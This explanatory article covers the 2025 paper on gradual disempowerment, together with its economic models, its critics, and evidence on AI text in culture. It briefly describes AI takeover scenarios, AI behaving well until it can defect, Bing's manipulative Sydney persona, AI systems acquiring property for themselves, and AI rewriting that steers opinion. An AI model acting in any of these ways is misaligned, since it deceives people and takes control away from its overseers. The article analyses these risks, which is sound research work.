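# Gradual Disempowerment: The 2025 Argument That Aligned AI Could Still Cost Humans Their Influence

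## What the paper claims and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, cumulative loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in running them, without any sudden seizure of power. Six researchers described the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, posted on the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025. The paper belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious or lasting harm. Most of the field's writing on catastrophe concerns AI systems that turn against the people who built them. The six researchers asked what would happen if AI systems never did this, but became cheaper and better workers, advisers and companions than people.

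Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. His co-authors on "Gradual Disempowerment" were Raymond Douglas of Telic Research; Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder; Deger Turan, then head of the forecasting platform Metaculus; David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal; and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at the AI company Anthropic.

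A shorter version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic conferences on AI. It is an eleven-page position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and it has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The abstract changed slightly. It refers to institutions aligned with human preferences instead of human interests, and a sentence about AI pursuing bad incentives more aggressively is now about AI amplifying existing misalignment. The conclusions did not soften, and the lay summary of *Position* on the conference's website repeats the preprint's executive summary, including the admission that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

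### The basic terms

Gradual Disempowerment uses "societal system" to mean a large structure, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people take part in and that shapes their collective future. Alignment usually describes how well an AI system does what people want, but the paper applies the word to institutions as well. An aligned economy, for example, is one that satisfies human wants, and it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. Because wants can change, an institution that first reshaped people's preferences and then met them would count as well aligned under the literal definition. This weakness matters a good deal when the paper discusses culture.

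*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways in which a societal system stays aligned, using coffee as an example. Customers who choose one brand over another, or refuse a brand because of how its growers live, deliberately influence the coffee trade, if only slightly. The paper calls this explicit alignment, which also includes voting, striking and regulating. The trade also needs people to pick, ship, roast and serve the coffee, so it has to pay wages they will accept and leave them fit to work the next day. The paper calls this implicit alignment, because it comes from the trade's dependence on human labour and not from customers' choices.

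The two overlap, since much of what people do to steer institutions deliberately works because the institutions need them. A strike is deliberate, and therefore explicit, but it only hurts an employer who cannot run the plant without the strikers. Coffee drinkers' choice of brand matters because they have money to spend, and most households get that money from wages.

Intent alignment is a narrower idea that applies only to AI systems. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator intends. Researchers call this single-single alignment when one AI serves one person or group. The definition doesn't require the operator's intentions to be good for anyone else, so an AI could be perfectly intent-aligned with a company or ministry that had stopped serving the public.

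Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence over outcomes shrinks. Suppose households account for 60 of the 100 units of spending in an economy. If total spending grows tenfold, to 1,000, while household spending doubles, to 120, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls from 60 per cent to 12. Producers then have far more reason to serve whoever spends the other 88 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, freedoms or a say in decisions. Both differ from power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains most of the influence and everyone else loses it.

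### The six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors build their case from six claims, in this order:

1. Economies, governments and the other large systems that people live in broadly produce what people want, although nothing in their nature guarantees it. This is an empirical claim about the present.
2. Two things keep them that way: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. This is empirical too, a claim about causes. It is hard to test because, as the authors point out, nobody has ever seen such a system without that dependence.
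3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both explicit and implicit alignment will weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. Here the predictions begin, with a conditional one.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively and widen the gap. That such rewards exist is an observation, and what AI will do with them is a forecast.
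5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest. Money buys influence over regulation, for instance, and favourable regulation makes more money. Anyone can observe the links today. That they will spread the damage is again a prediction.
6. If the systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to sustain themselves, and this would be an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. The sentence joins a prediction to a value judgement.

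The paper's argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If deliberate steering or ownership were enough on its own to keep institutions serving people, people would lose much less influence from the automation of jobs than the authors expect. One reader made this objection in the online discussion of the paper, noting that there have always been rich people who contribute neither labour nor thought and still keep their influence. The example is a good one, but it applies only to people who own a great deal, and it assumes that courts and police will keep enforcing property titles for owners the state no longer depends on.

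The claim about bad incentives does not depend on the account of implicit alignment. A company that profits from a compulsive product could use AI to make it more compulsive without dismissing any employees. A critic who rejects that account therefore still has to answer the claim that AI could strengthen bad incentives that already exist. On its own, though, this claim implies a worse version of familiar problems and does not clearly imply a permanent loss of control.

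The links between systems can amplify a decline only after it has begun in the economy, culture or the state, either because that system needs people less or because AI has strengthened its bad incentives. The same links can also spread correction, as when voters elect a government that taxes and regulates an industry. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors count only feedback that reinforces the risk, and that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. That is a little unfair, since they do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that firms which profit from replacing people will use the proceeds to sway states and public opinion, so their account includes opposition that fails. Jedlička's complaint still has force because they don't state the conditions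 under which opposition would succeed.

The final claim depends on all the others and on two premises the list leaves out. The drift begins only if systems come to depend less on people, and the authors expect this because they predict that decision-makers who resist replacing humans with AI will lose out to those who do not. The loss must also be irreversible, or it would only be a bad period in history. A reader who accepted every forecast but thought that comfortable people under benign machine administration had lost nothing of great value would call the outcome strange but not catastrophic.

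The six claims leave out whether individual AI systems obey their operators because the authors think the argument holds even if they do.

### How it differs from takeover and misuse

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a culprit, unlike an AI takeover or misuse. In the usual takeover story, an AI system with its own goals deceives its makers, gains power and eventually overpowers them. In misuse, a person or group uses an obedient AI for a harmful end, such as an attack or a coup. Gradual disempowerment can come from ordinary decisions. A firm hands a department over to AI because its rivals have done so and undercut it. A ministry does the same to clear a backlog. A lonely person finds AI better company than people. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, and no one has to want humans to lose influence.

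This also makes the scenario harder to picture. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that readers may struggle to imagine humans letting it happen when the AI systems involved are not actively deceiving anyone. Without a betrayal to detect, people would have no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

The boundary between gradual disempowerment and an AI takeover is less firm than it sounds. One of the paper's six authors wrote after publication that gradual disempowerment probably raises the risk of a takeover, much as a race between AI developers does, and acknowledged that the paper had barely explained the connection. The distinction from deliberate power-grabbing is also unclear. Another reply from the authors' side questioned whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab, and suggested that the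 slower events move, the less seizing power differs from growing to avoid falling behind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly friendly critical response, accepts that humans could lose influence without any AI explicitly seeking power, but treats the routes described as still depending on misaligned AI and as much less worrying than AI that does seek power.

### What the authors leave unclaimed

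The claim that institutions broadly serve people is one of degree. Kulveit and his co-authors do not say that today's economies or governments are just, and their point that AI could worsen bad incentives assumes that many already exist. One reader thought even this mild premise too generous, because people have benefited from systems that were poorly aligned all along, such as an economy that maximises output and ignores the widening gap in wealth. If that is right, AI would be continuing an old trend, and the contrast between an aligned present and a misaligned future would be less sharp.

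*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no probability or date for the outcome it describes. A participant in the online discussion put the chance of a range of similar outcomes at around 40 per cent, but that range included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, so the estimate does not give a figure for the paper's own thesis.

In the paper, "gradual" means that the loss of human influence has no single decisive moment. The term does not specify a number of years. Replying to critics, one of the authors gave a short version of the argument. If machines kept large numbers of people out of work for a long time, and nobody made major advances in alignment or cooperation, civilisation would probably serve people less and less well, and they would struggle to resist the change. The same author agreed that faster change would be a good objection to the scenario's plausibility. Displacement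 has to last long enough for institutions to drift, and an abrupt takeover or rescue would end that process early.

### Earlier versions of the idea

On 17 March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like*, a short essay in two parts. In the part called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure than the goals they really have. A police force can bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers. For a while people notice such problems and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people lose any real ability to steer. This closely resembles the 2025 argument, including Christiano's remark that people will be getting richer for some time while this goes on. However, he presented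 both parts as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", while Kulveit and his co-authors think that solving it would not be enough.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also cites Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter objected that this is inaccurate, and Christiano's essay supports the objection. The half of the essay called "going out with a bang" describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, they stop behaving well, and humans lose control in a rapid cascade of failures. Christiano doubted that a malicious AI would take its creators by surprise and quickly gain a decisive advantage, but he thought a sudden loss of control quite possible at a late stage, among systems that everyone already relied on.

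In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a scenario they call the production web. It is driven entirely by competition between firms, which plays a small part in Christiano's essay. Companies adopt AI tools for management, and the more automated companies outperform the others and in time trade mostly with one another, at a speed and complexity that people cannot follow. By the time people agree that the web does not serve their interests, they depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

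The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this family of scenarios accumulative. The existential-risk writer Toby Ord had held that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms, of the sort usually filed under ethics or social policy, can build up until they cross a critical threshold. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly converge until society collapses. Kulveit and his co-authors also doubt that the catastrophe must be a single moment, but their scenario doesn't require a collapse. The economy may keep growing and the state may keep functioning, for purposes that have less and less to do with the people who live there.

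## The economy when human labour is no longer needed

Coffee drinkers influence the coffee trade because they have wages to spend, and Kulveit and his co-authors base the economic part of their argument on this link between earning and spending. If a machine bakes bread for less than a baker does, she loses her wage. Unless she has other money, she stops buying coffee, and the growers and roasters lose a reason to care what she likes. Normally she would find other work, but the argument concerns an economy in which AI does nearly all the work and people like her find none. Producers then turn to whoever still has money: shareholders, governments, or other firms buying computing power and electricity.

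People also steer the economy through their jobs, when they choose suppliers, approve investments or decide whom to hire. Firms already leave some of these choices to software, for example in trading and logistics. As AI takes over more of them, people make fewer economic decisions, whatever happens to their incomes. People also become less able to put pressure on an industry by refusing to work for it on moral grounds, because an industry that has trouble recruiting today could staff itself with AI.

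Kulveit and his co-authors give two figures for the United States to show how much of the economy the loop covers. Consumer spending, they write, is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, has stayed at around 60 per cent "for over a century".

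These figures are adequate as rough sizes, but the claims that they have been stable are too strong. In the American national accounts, consumption has been about 68 per cent of GDP in recent years, up from nearer 60 per cent in the 1960s. The labour figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database whose series begin in 1950 and so do not cover a whole century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure of the labour share, which covers American businesses outside farming and begins in 1947, has drifted down from above 60 per cent to the mid-50s, with most of the fall after 2000. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, puts the historical capital share in rich countries at anywhere between 20 and 40 per cent.

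The argument can survive this, because it needs wages to be large but doesn't need them to be constant. If consumption is 70 per cent of GDP and pay is 60, then even if workers spent everything they earned, other sources would have to fund consumption worth a tenth of GDP. Dividends, rents, pensions, state benefits and borrowing already fund that part, and without wages they would have to fund all of it.

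### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and his co-authors describe four pressures on firms to use AI even where managers would rather keep people. One is competition from rivals that have already automated. The authors expect this competition to reduce human supervision as well as jobs, because a firm that waits for a manager to approve each decision loses to one whose AI system decides at least as well in seconds.

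AI is also far easier to scale up. Training one human accountant takes years, whereas a firm with one competent AI accountant can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing. Regulation adds to the difference in cost, because an employer of people must observe a minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions, which are not owed for software. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI as being in a "regulatory vacuum", which is too strong because a firm remains liable for much of what its software does, but the difference in cost is real.

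The last pressure is that people and firms stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over. A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years will take on fewer trainees now, so in five years it will have fewer experienced lawyers who could do the work instead, even if its prediction about AI was wrong.

A legislature that wanted to slow the change could remove AI's regulatory advantage by taxing AI labour or cutting taxes on employing people. It could also subsidise training for workers. It could do little about the copying of AI systems, and it could restrain competition only within its own borders.

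Economists' standard answer to forecasts of mass unemployment is that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can, at some wage, profitably do the work they are least bad at. Duvenaud, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, accepts this in principle but doubts that it would help much, because employing anyone involves supervision, delays and mistakes. Firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal. Once AI surgeons were clearly safer, a hospital that put a person in charge of an operation would look reckless, however little the person charged. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the wage at which hiring a human made sense might not cover the human's food.

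### Rising wages, then a collapse

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on 2018 work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguish this from worker-replacing technological change, in which machines can do the full range of human cognitive work and leave workers no related task to move to.

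The difference matters because workers have gained from machines that needed them, as long as workers were scarcer than machines. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers. A third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands, so as hammers accumulate, their owners earn less on each one and the people who use them earn more. The evidence for the past is good. Their essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. If robots can swing the hammers, this effect stops, and Trammell and Patel expect the capital share of income to rise to 1. They add that if some important goods still needed people, demand for those people would soar and the labour share could rise.

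Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path between these two conditions. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one of them holds back output.

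While machines are plentiful but can do only some tasks, people do the work machines cannot and earn much more than a machine would. Further automation helps them at first by making the rest of production cheaper, but it also crowds them into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks need. The surplus workers go back to work that a machine could do, and their competition pulls everyone's wage down to the return on capital.

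If Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital and L the supply of labour, this happens when

Φ / (1 − Φ) = K / L

Korinek and Suh's model starts with machines able to do 60.8 per cent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If capital never grew, wages would reach their floor once machines could do a share Φ = 4.6/5.6, or about 82 per cent, of tasks. By then the wage would have fallen from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units, and labour's share of income from 66 per cent to 18 per cent.

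Capital does grow, and that pushes wages up again, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

- If machines take over a constant small fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
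- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse early and begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

The last case is the basis for Korinek's warning in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall even if full automation never happens.

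The dates deserve little weight, because the 20-year and 5-year limits come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Korinek and Suh assume how fast the threshold rises. They also assume that innovation creates no new elementary tasks. On their view, a new job such as writing prompts for AI recombines old abilities like reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. A reader who thinks that new kinds of work will keep appearing beyond the reach of machines has reason to doubt this part of the model.

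Several extensions of their model change the outlook for wages. If output also depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even on the mildest path. They peak after about ten years if the fixed resource has a 10 per cent share of output. If AI automates research, all incomes rise, including wages. And if a society chooses to reserve enough work for humans, perhaps as judges and priests, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

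*Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates its economic scenario with a chart, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, of wages rising and then collapsing. The simulations support the scenario less than the chart suggests, because their model has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When machines can do everything, this household loses most of its wage but becomes very rich, because output grows by 18 per cent a year. The model therefore shows how people could stop earning from work, but it cannot show them losing economic influence, because nobody else owns any capital.

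### Who gets the income

A little arithmetic makes the missing step visible. Let s be the labour share and k the fraction of capital income that goes to humans, as opposed to AI systems or organisations that no longer benefit any person. The human share of all income is then

H = s + k(1 − s)

| Labour share (s) | Capital income going to humans (k) | Human share of income (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
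| 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Full automation on its own moves the economy from the top row to the third, and H stays at 1. H falls to about a third only if people also stop receiving most of the income from capital. With a labour share of 0.6, as in the second row, losing 70 per cent of capital income would reduce people's share by 28 percentage points. With a labour share of 0.05, the same loss would reduce it by about 66 points. Wages therefore protect people against losing ownership, and automation removes that protection even if no property changes hands.

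*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, and by default humans own the capital. Competition may force a firm to let AI run everything, but it gives the owners no reason to let AI keep the profits. An owner can compete perfectly well by telling her AI systems to make as much money as possible for her, without supervising them. So none of the four pressures explains a fall in k.

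H would still be 1 if one person owned everything, and Trammell and Patel think the economy would drift that way without a heavy worldwide tax on capital. They start from current inequality in the United States, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or less than none. The poorest half hold about half of what they own in housing, which would gain little from automation. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), complains that he kept losing track of the different parts of their argument: how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who actually pays a tax. Treating s and k separately at least distinguishes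 what happens to wages from what happens to ownership. Extreme inequality would be a disaster for most people, but it is power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment, because a few humans would still decide what the economy was for.

H also does not measure how much of the economy produces things that people consume. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formula for long-run saving implies that the household consumes 44 per cent of output, well below the American share today, and invests the other 56 per cent. The household chooses this in order to consume more later, so an economy devoted largely to building machines does not prove that people have lost control of it.

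### Whether owners would keep their share

The fullest argument that owning capital would not preserve human influence is *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Kulveit and his co-authors cite it in their replies to critics. Millidge starts from the landowning aristocracies of pre-industrial Europe. They owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investment, so they should have dominated the industrial economy. Instead, they were minor players within a century or two. In many countries this took violence, but in others they declined peacefully. Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as his example.

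Millidge gives five reasons. First, wealth took new forms, and owning farmland did not bring ownership of factories and railways. Second, landowners could not just buy shares in everything, because most of the growth went to new firms that were hard to find and often needed little outside money. Third, landlords had been able to take almost all of a tenant's surplus because everyone knew what a field would yield, but only the industrialist knew what his factory was worth, so he kept much of the gain. Fourth, fast growth diluted old fortunes. Fifth, shareholders have little say over managers, who know the business better and care about it more than any scattered investor does.

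He thinks dilution is almost mathematically unavoidable. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold half after 69 rounds. If they lose 50 per cent each time, which is closer to his reading of history, they hold 3 per cent after five. Both calculations assume that owners recover none of what they lose. If humans lose a fraction l of their share in each round but recover a fraction r of the newcomers' share, for instance through taxes, their share settles at r/(r + l). Losing 1 per cent and recovering 3 per cent would leave them with three quarters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing any AI earnings at more than half, which would be ample if governments were able and willing to collect the tax. People living on the proceeds would depend on the state.

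Readers of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disputed its history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who kept their titles, and omits both the much larger class that once lived off land and the people ruined by conquest and land reform. Nobody gave figures that would settle the question. Millidge himself thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better than they would have without industry, because they have modern medicine and travel. Duvenaud's understanding is that the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Their disagreement matters little for relative disempowerment, since both agree that the landowners' share of wealth and power shrank.

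The analogy has a more serious weakness. The people who displaced the aristocrats had their own ambitions and a legal right to keep what they made. For human owners to suffer the same fate, AI systems would have to acquire wealth for themselves, as the industrialists did, rather than be owned, as steam engines were. Another commenter argued that if humans had AI that was both competitive and thoroughly aligned with them, the situation would resemble an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them. Millidge partly concedes the point, since his argument presupposes independent AI agents that accumulate wealth for themselves, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in AI autonomy.

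Kulveit and his co-authors say briefly that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin sketched how AI systems could come to own things. They, or people on their behalf, would campaign for legal personhood, and he thought a society of increasingly capable and charismatic machines could not refuse for ever. Duvenaud agreed that refusing would be unstable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues that once the law allowed AI to hold property, AI systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them and end up with all the capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that AI workers are cheap to copy, so they would compete one another's pay down to the cost of the computing they run on and have nothing left to save. This assumes near-perfect competition. Companies compete too, but some still build up large reserves because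 they have a secret, a patent or a head start.

Duvenaud's present-day example of exclusion is that most of the large AI companies were private when he spoke, so an ordinary person who foresaw their success had no direct way to invest. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. This exclusion is a good reason to expect inequality, but it does little to show that k will fall, because the investors in private companies are also human.

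Owners might also keep their income but lose control of what they own. A shareholder in an index fund today receives dividends from hundreds of companies and influences none of them. If AI ran those companies at a speed and complexity that no human board could follow, everyone who owned anything would be in that position. The harm would depend on the AI managers' goals. If they reliably served the owners, not understanding their decisions would be tolerable, as it is for a patient with a good surgeon. If they pursued the firm's growth for its own sake, they would pay dividends only as long as something forced them to.

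Owners would receive income from their capital only as long as someone enforced their legal right to it. Duvenaud calls these future owners a "small rump of legacy humans" who produce nothing and decide nothing, but hold title to a machine economy perhaps thousands of times larger than today's. He doubts that the people or machines running such an economy would respect those titles forever, particularly if land or energy became scarce. People living on capital alone could not start again after losing it, as wage earners can after losing their savings. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting a small rent indefinitely, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

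If they did go on collecting it, the result might resemble the "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway" that Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes from another blog. In that future, AI does for everyone what oil revenue does for Norwegians. Everyone lives well, but anyone without a lot of capital has no chance of affecting the wider world.

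If AI can do nearly all work, the economic argument gives good reason to expect that wages will stop being most people's main source of income. It gives weaker reason to expect that humans as a whole will lose that income, because this depends on AI systems acting for themselves or for institutions instead of their owners, or on the state no longer protecting those owners.

### What the labour market shows so far

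The evidence on employment is early and mixed. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that were recruiting staff to introduce generative AI with firms that were not. From 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to the other firms, while their senior employment kept growing. The drop came mostly from slower hiring rather than dismissals. This is roughly what *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict if firms had begun to invest less in people at the start of their careers. But firms that advertise for AI staff differ from other firms in many ways, and the comparison starts just after a hiring boom in technology ended.

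Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official pay records. Many of the workers used AI chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. This finding and a fall in hiring of beginners can both be true, since a firm may hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both findings rest on data that stop by early 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

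The fall in the American labour share is also a poor test, because most of it came before generative AI existed. Steady wages would not refute the forecast either, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations pay holds up or rises until shortly before it collapses. Their model suggests it is more useful to watch whether workers displaced by automation find better-paid tasks that machines cannot do or return to work that machines can do.

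None of these data measure k, the share of capital income that reaches people. Practically all capital income still reaches people, however unequally, because no legal system yet lets an AI system own property in its own right. A fall in k would appear in company registers, tax records and court rulings on who may own what, but might not appear in statistics on jobs and pay.

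## Culture when ideas no longer need human carriers

People could keep all their income and still lose their influence over culture, by which Kulveit and his co-authors mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Their account borrows from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models in the 1980s of how customs spread. These models treat a recipe, a prayer or a way of settling disputes as a cultural variant. Variants that people copy more often become common, much as some genes do, whether or not they are good for anybody.

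Until now, every cultural variant has needed people. A printing press can copy a recipe, but the recipe has no effect until somebody reads it and cooks. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence protects people in two ways. Ideas that help their holders tend to spread because those people do well and others copy them, while ideas that ruin their holders tend to disappear with them because communities that keep such ideas lose out to their neighbours. This only loosely limits how harmful a lasting culture can be, since a harmful custom can survive for centuries if it is appealing or brings some offsetting benefit.

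In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. The example fits only roughly, since most ordinary believers married and had children, and it took a crusade and the Inquisition to destroy the sect. But the argument applies to communities that are defeated by rivals as well as those that fail to reproduce.

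An idea that harms its believers can survive if AI keeps winning people over to it. Suppose the harm means that each year every 100 believers win over 10 newcomers while 30 leave or die. The number of believers then falls by a fifth every year, to about 11 per cent of its original level after ten years. If AI accounts also win over 20,000 people a year, however many believers there are, the number settles at 100,000, where yearly gains equal yearly losses. It stays there for as long as the accounts keep running, though the believers fare as badly as before. People still have to find the idea convincing, so much depends on how well AI persuades.

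Duvenaud thinks this limit on harmful ideas had weakened before AI arrived. Rich societies can survive bad customs for longer, and a single global culture leaves few rivals to replace it if it fails. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who worries that culture is now drifting without anyone controlling it. If they are right, some of the drift that people may later blame on AI would have happened anyway.

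Defining alignment as giving people what they want works badly for culture, because culture shapes many of those wants. If AI entertainment taught people not to care about governing themselves, a culture without self-government would satisfy them. Kulveit and his co-authors concede in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, and reply that one can still ask how it affects human welfare. That is reasonable, but welfare is a different standard from preference, and they do not say how to judge welfare.

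### AI as writer, editor and audience

AI weakens the two protections only if it takes over the work people do in passing ideas on, such as writing, choosing what others see, and reading or listening.

AI's share of culture is easiest to measure in writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

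Most of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most central ones. The estimate counts pages rather than readers, so it probably overstates how much AI text people read. It also includes pages that a person wrote and AI polished.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that about 9 per cent of 186,000 articles published online by 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025 contained AI text. Small local papers used it most, but prominent writers used it too. In the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. A manual check of 200 flagged articles from the wider sample found that 96.5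 per cent of the authors had not disclosed it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a lower share in medicine, with AI text in 2.7 per cent of 7,251 articles published since January 2022, although that average includes months before ChatGPT existed.

The amount of AI text does not show who chose the ideas in it. Even when people write their own posts and only ask AI to improve them, it can change the opinions they express. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tests this by having Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, improve human-written posts on contested subjects. The rewriting shifted the average stance on every subject, towards approval on all but atheism. On abortion, a more conservative opening to the instructions weakened the shift and could reverse it. A company that writes the instructions for a popular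 editing tool could therefore push many posts in one direction while each writer believed the opinion was their own.

AI also chooses between texts, for instance when a shopping assistant recommends a product. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes tests in which language models choosing between product descriptions or abstracts of academic papers favoured those written by language models. If such tools decide what people see, writers have a reason to suit their writing to the models' preferences, just as many video makers already adapt their videos to recommendation algorithms.

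There is much less evidence of AI acting as an audience. Duvenaud expects AI agents to talk increasingly to one another and develop their own norms, but none of these studies measures that. Whether AI becomes an audience matters a good deal because an idea that depends on human readers has to appeal to them, even if AI wrote it.

### What the Sydney example shows

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents the Sydney persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat as an early case of a cultural strain that lasts because machines reproduce it easily. In early 2023 the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved like a moody character, defensive about its identity and at times hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about them, and those texts ended up in the data used to train later models. Microsoft changed Bing within weeks, but a few lines of prompting can bring out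 similar behaviour in other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and his co-authors add that the Sydney persona has done little harm.

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write children's stories under three conditions: with no special instructions, with Bing's original instructions, and with only the sentence "You are Sydney". In stories from the third condition, they recognised the original Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. In 2023 that habit was probably due to a badly chosen technical setting that newer models do not share. They give an example but no count, and they did not attempt a full analysis of style.

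The case shows that one company's AI can influence another's without anyone planning it, but it is weak evidence that machines have begun to select culture. People spread Sydney because they found it funny or alarming, and later models play the part when someone asks them to, just as they can play Sherlock Holmes. To show that Sydney survived because machines reproduce it easily, researchers would have to compare it with human-made characters that people had written about just as much. AI companies also now adjust their public models to keep Sydney from reappearing, so people are still successfully steering this part of culture.

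### Faster change, even if people still choose

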